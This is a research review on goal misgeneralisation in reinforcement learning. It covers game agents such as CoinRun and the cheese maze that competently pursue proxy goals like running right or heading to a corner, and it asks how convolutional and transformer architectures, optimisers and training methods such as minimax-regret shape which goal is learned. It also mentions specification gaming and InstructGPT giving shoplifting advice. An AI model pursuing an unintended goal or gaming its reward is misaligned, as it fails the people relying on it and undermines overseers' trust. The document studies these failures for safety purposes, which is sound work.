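# Goal misgeneralisation and the inductive biases of transformers and convolutional networks

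## What goal misgeneralisation is, and how a network's design can favour the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training reward was correct. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a neural network that computes a policy, a mapping from observations to actions. Nobody writes a goal into the network, so researchers have to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. If two goals would have produced the same behaviour throughout training, researchers cannot tell from the training record which one the agent has learned.

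*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The walls change from one maze to the next, so the mouse must learn to navigate, but the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If it were there in every training maze, "go to the cheese" (the intended goal) and "go to the top-left corner" (the proxy goal) would always require the same path and earn the same reward. If the cheese were then moved to the middle, a mouse with the intended goal would walk to it, while a mouse with the proxy goal would still navigate efficiently, but to an empty corner. This could happen even though the mouse was only ever rewarded for reaching the cheese.

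Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning, including video-game agents that went to where the reward used to be. A network's architecture, the layout of its computations that engineers fix before training, can influence whether it learns to pursue the cheese or the corner. Most of the evidence concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, and transformers, which use a learned weighting called attention to combine information from all parts of the input. Langosco and colleagues used a single convolutional design for all their game-playing agents, so their experiments alone cannot show what that design contributed.

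### Incompetence and faulty rewards

A system can also have a capability failure, in which it stops doing anything sensible in a new setting. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot often visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. Its competence left it with a lower reward than standing still or moving at random, which would usually have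 earned 0 or 1.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. Improving that model should reduce capability failures, but it can worsen goal misgeneralisation if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, in which a system behaves badly but still scores well because its designers rewarded something they did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by their feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralisation.

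Telling goal misgeneralisation apart from faulty feedback can require facts that are hard to get. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training questions were mostly innocuous, so that the goal "be informative" matched the intended goal on nearly all of them. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first and may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct, even after asking one of the model's developers.

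### A test for goal-directed behaviour

With enough ingenuity, one can read a goal into almost anything, so phrases like "competently pursues a goal" need a careful definition. Langosco and colleagues took theirs from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and Devices* builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and aims. In that paper, a device is a system described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by what it optimises. A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally short. The agent description suits the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because its mechanism is an enormous list of weights,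 while "it wants to win at Go" is brief and predicts a lot.

To turn this into a calculation, take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did. Average its probability over many possible goals $R$, and separately over many possible devices $d$, with prior weights $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

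If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule also ranks the candidate goals, raising or lowering the weight of each $R$ according to how well it predicts the trajectory.

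They tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal, and the agent description allowed for random slips at an unknown rate. A device could react only to its last move and the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Explained as agent | Explained as device | Probability of agent |
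|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moves; policy still heads for the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moves; policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising policy, the gap between 14.1 and 30 makes the agent description roughly eight million times more probable than the device description. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised one route. If it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to cross that route. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of about 69. The two descriptions score 72 and 69, so neither does better than guessing.

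The misgeneralising policy and the fully successful one get almost the same result on the test. This is expected, because the test measures goal-directedness, while the reward is used to judge whether the goal was the right one. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward. The trajectories are also scripted rather than produced by a trained network, so the figures validate a definition but provide no evidence about architecture.

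The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues took a more modest approach with their trained game-playing agents, naming a plausible proxy goal and checking whether the behaviour fitted it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a deeper objection, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues partly concede this, since their answer depends on the observer's priors. The objection is less serious for a comparison of two architectures, because one can apply the same priors to both. A more practical difficulty is that an agent's weak skills can hide its goal, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supplements behavioural tests with probes, which are small decoders used to look for plans and beliefs in a model's internal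 activity.

Shah and colleagues avoid the mixtures. Their definition covers any learning system and sets two conditions. The system's behaviour in the new setting must fit some unintended goal, and the system must also be capable of the intended one, meaning that a little tuning would enable it to achieve that goal. They call this account of capability provisional. The capability condition excludes a case that the agent-and-device test would count, in which a system pursues the proxy because the intended task has become too hard for it.

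### When training leaves the goal open

The maze with its cheese always in the corner is an example of what *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution $\sigma$ available in training. Suppose also that in some new situation every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$. Then a training method that can output any policy optimal in training can output one that misgeneralises. The proof needs little more than the definitions, because every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ in training is also optimal for $U$ there.

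Exact ambiguity is a strong condition, and goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and assume that training stops within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average reward (on a scale from 0 to 1). If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can still produce a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. For example, with a tolerance of one per cent, moving the cheese in one maze out of a hundred may not prevent this.

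A near-tie of this sort arose in a small grid game from Shah and colleagues. Apples earn a point, collisions with monsters lose one, and shields earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The agent trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields all the time was nearly as good as collecting them only when needed. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, removed the problem.

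These theorems show that misgeneralisation is possible, but not how often it happens. Real training always has some inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues assume a training method with no preference among equally capable policies, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias.

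Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, because an agent that has only memorised sequences of moves will suffer a capability failure instead. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later, since a policy pursuing an uncorrelated goal would not have scored well in training. Both conditions are easily met, because nearly every real task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. Even when both hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it rests on features that are simple or that the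 network favours, or because it yields reward more often along the way. Shah and colleagues add that chance also affects the outcome, for instance through the random starting weights, which vary with the seed of a training run.

### How convolution and attention process an image

Architecture enters through that phrase "features that the network favours". To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, commonly three by three. It lays the filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum at that spot of a new grid. Then it does the same at the next spot, with the same weights $w$:

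$$y_{i,j}=\sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}\,x_{i+a,\,j+b}.$$

A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so a filter that has learned to respond to yellow edges in one corner responds to them everywhere. If the object shifts, the response shifts with it, a property called translation equivariance. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network has to combine information over many layers to relate distant parts of the image.

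The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into square patches instead. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196. The network turns each patch into a vector, and from each vector it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Patch $i$ then takes in a weighted sum of the values of all patches, where

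$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights depend on what the vectors contain, and distance as such plays no part. A patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer.

Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues add to each patch a learned vector for its place in the sequence. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the network has to learn from examples even which patches are neighbours. Because position is an explicit part of the input, the network can use it as a cue (a feature that predicts the right answer in training) from the first layer on.

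A convolutional network can pick up position indirectly, even though a filter's output depends on what lies under it and not on where it is. In the toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, learned to classify the shapes by location and fell to chance when they moved. Geirhos and colleagues conclude in a footnote that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from learning such a rule.

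That is too strong. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found a surprising amount of absolute position information in commonly used convolutional networks. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, traced it to zero padding, the frame of zeros that engineers put around an image so that filters can operate at its edge. The frame differs from anything in the picture, so it marks the border, and deeper layers can pass that information inwards. Networks without padding did not encode position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that even averaging each filter's output over the whole image does not erase the information, because some of it lies in which filters respond. Game-playing agents can also use position through the fully connected layers that usually follow their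 convolutional ones. Elsewhere in their article, Geirhos and colleagues write only that convolutions make location harder to use. That weaker statement fits the evidence, including the convolutional agents that ran to the wrong place.

Built-in bias seems to matter less for accuracy when there is plenty of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 to 300 million images, the transformers matched or surpassed them, and the paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) treats every pixel as its own patch, which removes the preference for neighbouring pixels, and the model still works well. Both findings concern accuracy, however, not which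 goal a network learns. If the cheese lies in the corner in all 300 million pictures, a network can't learn from them whether the goal is the cheese or the corner.

### Other sources of inductive bias

Geirhos and colleagues list four contributors to inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the objective and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights after each error). An effect that seems to come from the architecture may actually come from any of the other three.

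The choice of optimiser also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that plain gradient descent leads a small two-layer network to a straight boundary between two classes, a case of simplicity bias, the tendency to settle on simple rules. Adam, the standard optimiser in much of deep learning, leads the same network to a curved boundary that uses more features, and it also generalised better on datasets with misleading correlations. However, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, also loses the simplicity bias and learns all features at once, which made it do worse than stochastic gradient descent in an example with a spurious feature. Presumably, learning more features helps when the misleading cue is the simple one, and hurts when a learner with a simplicity bias would never have learned the misleading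 cue.

Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training objective for classifiers, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor that works. They also warn that collecting more data rarely removes a misleading correlation. For example, if cows nearly always stand on grass, most new photographs of cows will also show grass.

Pretraining, the earlier training on other data that most current systems receive, also matters. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained from scratch relied more heavily on shortcuts than pretrained ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats training history as a variable, using agents that learn to seek first one object and then another.

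### From a classifier's shortcut to an agent's goal

Much of what researchers know about how architecture affects the cues a network uses comes from image classifiers. A shortcut is a cue that works in training, is not the intended basis for the decision, and fails elsewhere, like the position of the stars and moons. Shortcuts closely resemble proxy goals, and under the broad definition of Shah and colleagues, a classifier could in principle misgeneralise its goal. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because a system's grasp of how the environment works (its capabilities) can be separated from what it treats as rewarding (its goal) in reinforcement learning, but the two are hard to separate in a classifier. For example, when a tiny alteration to a photograph flips the label, the network's skill may have broken down, or it may have competently used a feature that nobody meant it to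 use.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies from shortcut reward functions. A mouse that always turns up and left at junctions has a shortcut policy, and it will get stuck in some mazes. If it instead backtracks and goes round obstacles to reach the empty corner, it behaves as if the corner were the reward. A classifier gives one answer per picture and has no obstacles to get round, so experiments on classifiers cannot separate the two, though they can show which cues an architecture learns most readily. This is relevant to agents if proxies tend to rest on those cues, but an agent's goal also depends on when rewards arrive and what the agent happens to explore.

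### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Even among classifiers, it is hard to isolate the effect of the architecture. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) describes fair comparison as "fraught with difficulty", and its results show that which architecture looks better depends on the data, even under a careful protocol. Convolutional networks beat the plain vision transformer when both were trained only on ImageNet, with the same training length, regularisation and image augmentation (random cropping, blending and similar distortions). Pretraining on a larger set helped the transformers more and made them competitive.

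Some published gaps between transformers and convolutional networks have closed when researchers trained both in similar ways. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) trained both for 100 passes through the data, rather than the 300 customary for transformers. According to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the transformer's supposed advantage against adversarial attacks vanished once the convolutional network got the same augmentation and optimiser, but an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of images remained, which the researchers attributed to attention itself on the basis of ablations. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared only models trained on the same ImageNet photographs and found average accuracies of 32.49 per cent for convolutional networks and 31.24 per cent for vision transformers, a difference well within chance.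 *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) does not compare the two families because its transformers had trained with extra augmentation.

The choice of optimiser complicates comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that AdamW (a variant of Adam) gave lower error for vision transformers trained from scratch, while stochastic gradient descent gave lower error for convolutional networks. Using one optimiser for both therefore puts one architecture at a disadvantage, but using the better optimiser for each changes the simplicity bias along with the architecture. The better optimiser can also differ between studies, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found Adam slightly better for their convolutional networks too. The safest course is to train each architecture with each optimiser.

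Two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different cues, and a test set that preserves the correlation between those cues found in training will not reveal the difference. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point and relies mainly on conflict tests, in which cues that agreed in training point to different answers. It also tests networks on images that suppress one cue at a time.

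Architectures are harder to compare when they are trained as agents, because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. Two architectures that start on identical mazes soon learn from different experience. Experimenters can match the levels, reward, number of steps and network size, and repeat the training over several seeds, but they cannot match the data unless they stop the agents from choosing their own actions.

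## CoinRun and the cheese maze: game-playing agents that head for the wrong place

None of the best-known game experiments compares a convolutional network with a transformer, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, still trains convolutional agents on generated mazes. But the experiments do show what these agents learn when their training fits more than one goal, and how much evidence it takes to change what they learn.

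### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite of video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of the level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the episode. Nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

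In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The agent used a residual convolutional network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They took the design from an earlier agent, IMPALA, but left out its memory, so the network chose each action from the current frame alone.

After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained with other random seeds behaved the same way.

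An agent that runs through a whole level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed visible coins less often than this estimate implies, even when every coin in training had been at the end. So the coin influenced the agent's route somewhat, though usually not enough.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the experiment with a different set-up. They also used a residual convolutional network, but theirs fed into an LSTM, which carries information from one frame to the next. They changed the training algorithm (V-MPO instead of PPO) and the optimiser (RMSProp instead of Adam), and used a pool of about 100 million levels. Averaged over ten seeds, the result was the same. The agent ran to the end of the level, and the team's videos show it still dodging monsters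 in episodes that eventually time out with no reward. Making the coin invisible hardly changed its score, so this agent seems to have ignored the coin altogether.

Training on a thousand times as many levels did not help, because the coin was at the end of all of them. The replication also makes it unlikely that PPO, Adam or the lack of memory caused the failure, but it cannot rule out the convolutional layers as a cause, since both teams used them. Convolution makes absolute position harder to use, but that does little to prevent this failure, because an agent can keep pressing "right" without using its position.

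### Cheese in the corner, and too many keys

In the Procgen version of the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right-hand corner during training. When they put it in random places after training, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Reaching the corner is harder than running right in CoinRun, because each maze needs a new route. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that one of these networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, often but not always heads for the corner.

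In both games, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training. Agents can also learn the wrong goal when the match is looser, as in Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it nearly always made sense to look for another key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This lowered its return, because the training objective discounts later rewards. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because that goal is less sparse than opening chests.

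Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. A convolutional network could easily make this mistake, since a filter that responds to a key in the maze will respond to a similar picture in the inventory. A vision transformer also applies the same weights to every patch of the image, but it receives each patch's position, which might help it tell keys in the inventory from keys in the maze. Langosco and colleagues did not try a vision transformer.

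### How much contrary evidence corrected the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels in which a small share had randomly placed coins. With 2 per cent of such levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and it went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. In both experiments, a little contrary evidence was enough to override most of any preference the networks had for running to the end.

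The problem was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right-hand corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Training with larger regions improved performance in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because by then the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

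One possible reason is that the corner remained a good place to start looking. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a mouse that took a ten-step detour to the corner before finding the cheese nearby would lose only about 1 per cent of the reward. This explanation is untested, and the comparison with DeepMind's CoinRun agent was not controlled, because the two agents differed in network, algorithm and number of levels as well as in the game.

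### One network, two proxies

PPO is an actor-critic method, so the network has two outputs. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning how much reward is still to come. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error of its estimates, and makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated. Only the actor determines what the trained agent does. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, both outputs came from small feedforward networks on top of one shared convolutional trunk.

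The researchers showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which pixels most affected the estimates. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although this analysis could not rule out some effect of the coin. The critic had apparently learned to assign a high value to reaching the wall.

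Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, in which case it should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and continued to the right. Yet in a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases.

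This makes it hard to attribute an agent's particular proxy to the convolutional architecture. The actor and the critic used the same convolutional features and learned from the same episodes, but they learned different proxies. The difference more likely came from their tasks. The critic had to predict reward, and in training the wall was a very good sign that reward was close. The actor had to choose a button, and "right" was usually the correct one.

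*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and the critic separate networks in PPO agents on Procgen, and measured what information each one extracted. Compared with shared features, the critic's features contained 35 per cent more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's contained 20 per cent less. The actor's features contained 23 per cent more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's 48 per cent less. Garcin and colleagues attribute the split to the different learning objectives, and argue that shared features generally cannot be optimal for both. Their evidence comes from separate networks, whereas the CoinRun agent had a shared trunk, so its two proxies must have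 diverged in the layers above.

The trunk could still explain why the coin had little effect on either the actor or the critic. Perhaps its features represented walls and open ground better than a small yellow object. Testing this would require replacing the trunk with a transformer and changing nothing else, which Langosco and colleagues did not do. Their result also implies that even if a critic learned to value the coin correctly, the actor it trains could still learn to run right.

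### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Another of Shah and colleagues' game agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, though it did not always prefer them to apples. It used a small convolutional network with two layers, each with 16 filters of 3×3 squares. As in Keys and Chests, the proxy had stopped being useful, in this case because the agent itself had destroyed the monsters.

The same small design controlled an agent that earned a point for every tree it chopped down. This agent had no separate test phase and was never reset, so the effects of its actions lasted. Trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. By Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree appearing is about 22 per cent with five trees standing and 9 per cent with one, but only one in a million with none. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its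 world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation because everything the agent had experienced until then was consistent with "chop as fast as possible". It is a borderline case, since one could also say the agent had not finished learning. Either way, the agent's small convolutional network could learn the intended behaviour, and later did.

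The agent that followed a bad guide from one wrong sphere to the next had a different kind of network, with a 512-unit LSTM at its core. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, added a training objective that made the network predict where its companion was. Agents trained without this objective failed to solve even part of the task. The paper calls it an "attention loss", but it is unrelated to the attention in a transformer.

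The training schedule seems to have mattered too. In a small, flat world, an agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route after the expert had disappeared, and finally to work out the route by itself. When the researchers made the world larger as the agent improved, it never reached that last stage. The agent that Shah and colleagues tested was trained on an expanded version of this schedule, in which obstacles, terrain and the expert's speed also varied, so following a guide remained useful. The original researchers suggested training with a wider range of companions so that the agent would learn to choose whom to follow.

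These agents all stayed competent while doing the wrong thing, but they followed different proxies. Depending on what had worked in training, they pursued a direction, a place, an object that had once been useful, a fast rate of chopping or a companion. Researchers constructed most of these examples deliberately, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

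### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

If a few contrary levels can correct a goal, a training method could look for such levels and use them more often. This is the idea behind the 2025 work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Standard training maximises average reward, so it can leave a proxy in place if few levels contradict it. Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return that the policy $\pi$ actually gets:

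$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away in the middle of a maze, and the mouse goes to the empty corner and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is about 0.98, and the mouse gets nothing. Its regret in that maze is therefore about 0.98, however rare such mazes are in training.

Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, while the agent learns to keep that regret low. A mouse that always goes to the corner would then see mostly mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. A policy that is optimal in every level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an average return within $\varepsilon$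 of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets later. Only such policies meet this bound for every mixture.

To test the method, they built three sets of 13 by 13 mazes. One had the cheese in the top left-hand corner, one had it on a dish (with the dish as the proxy), and one was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with runs at zero and 100 per cent for comparison. The agents again used PPO and a convolutional network modelled on IMPALA, and trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests.

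Agents given standard training on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy unless about 10 per cent or more of the levels contradicted it in the corner maze and Keys and Chests, or about 1 per cent or more in the dish maze. They still performed well in ordinary levels, so this was not a general loss of skill. In the dish maze, extending training to 1,500 million steps helped a little, but when contrary levels were very rare, the agents still did worse than those trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

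Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the corner maze, agents trained with either method learned the intended goal when only 1 per cent of levels were contrary, and some versions needed fewer. ACCEL was the most robust when it was given the exact best return for each level, which the researchers computed with a graph algorithm. It then resisted goal misgeneralisation in all three environments, even with one contrary level in 100,000. Neither method did much to prevent goal misgeneralisation when there were no contrary levels, unless the researchers let ACCEL's edits create them, for example by moving the cheese.

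The exact best return is rarely available outside such small worlds, so a practical version has to estimate it, for instance from the agent's highest score so far in the level. In Keys and Chests this estimate was so poor that ACCEL did worse than standard training. An agent is unlikely to get a high score by chance in a level with few chests, so its regret there looks smaller than it is. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds that current estimates are not good enough to identify the most difficult levels.

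An adversary that looks for low reward rather than high regret is simpler, but it does not solve the problem. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly drawn mazes. An agent cannot learn anything about its goal from an unsolvable maze. An adversary that looks for high regret does not favour these mazes, because their regret is zero.

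The guarantee also assumes that designers can produce the situations in which the goals call for different behaviour, and that the reward is correct in those situations. The first assumption would be hard to satisfy if nobody had thought of the relevant situation, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may well be wrong in unusual cases. The guarantee is weaker still if the agent cannot observe everything relevant about the level. The regret-based runs also took about twice as long to compute as the standard ones in the two cheese environments.

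In the dish maze, the way the input represented the cheese and the dish was enough to shift which one the agent pursued, even though the design of the convolutional network stayed the same. The agents saw the maze as a stack of grids rather than a picture, with each grid marking the positions of one kind of object. The cheese had one grid, while the dish had six identical ones, which the researchers added to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave the dish only one grid, even standard training became fairly resistant to goal misgeneralisation, and each increase in the number of copies made it more likely to fail.

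## How a convolutional agent stores and uses the location of its goal

A mouse that runs to the top right-hand corner must be able to tell that corner from the rest of the picture. Convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so information about position has to come from another part of the design. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, an obvious source is the step that joins the convolutional layers to the rest of the network.

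### From pixels to a move

The maze agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image. Its 15 convolutional layers form three groups of five. Each group applies one convolution, halves the width and height by keeping only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, and then applies four more convolutions. The three groups produce maps of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 cells, in that order. Each map has many channels, and each channel is the output of one filter across all the cells.

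At the standard width of this design, the last map is 8 × 8 with 32 channels, which makes 2,048 numbers. The network flattens the map into one long row, and a fully connected layer turns that row into 256 numbers. From these, the actor chooses a move and the critic estimates the value. The maze agent has the same layout with more channels.

If $F_{c,i,j}$ is the value of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the last map, unit $u$ of the fully connected layer computes

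$$h_u=b_u+\sum_{c,i,j}W_{u,c,i,j}\,F_{c,i,j}$$

before its activation function. The weights $W$ depend on $i$ and $j$, so every position has its own. A unit can respond strongly to a feature in the top right-hand cells and ignore the same feature everywhere else. This makes "top right" very easy to read off.

Most modern image classifiers average each channel over all positions instead, a step called global average pooling:

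$$h_u=b_u+\sum_{c}V_{u,c}\Big(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}F_{c,i,j}\Big).$$

The averaged layer is the flattened layer with the restriction that $W_{u,c,i,j}$ must equal $V_{u,c}/64$ at every position. This reduces the number of weights from 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 to 32 × 256 = 8,192. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole standard network has 626,256 parameters, 83.76 per cent of them in the layer after flattening, which is not convolutional.

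A position in the picture means different things in different games. The maze game shows the whole maze from a fixed viewpoint, so the top right of the picture is also the top right of the maze. CoinRun keeps the agent at the centre of the picture, so flattening helps the network distinguish obstacles ahead of the agent from those behind it, but doesn't help it determine how far the agent has come through the level.

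The edges of the picture are a second source of position information. The map shrinks only at the pooling steps, so the convolutions must be padding its edges. Islam and colleagues trained a VGG network from scratch with and without zero padding. Without padding, the network was much worse at picking out the most prominent object in a photograph and at labelling every pixel, two tasks that depend on position.

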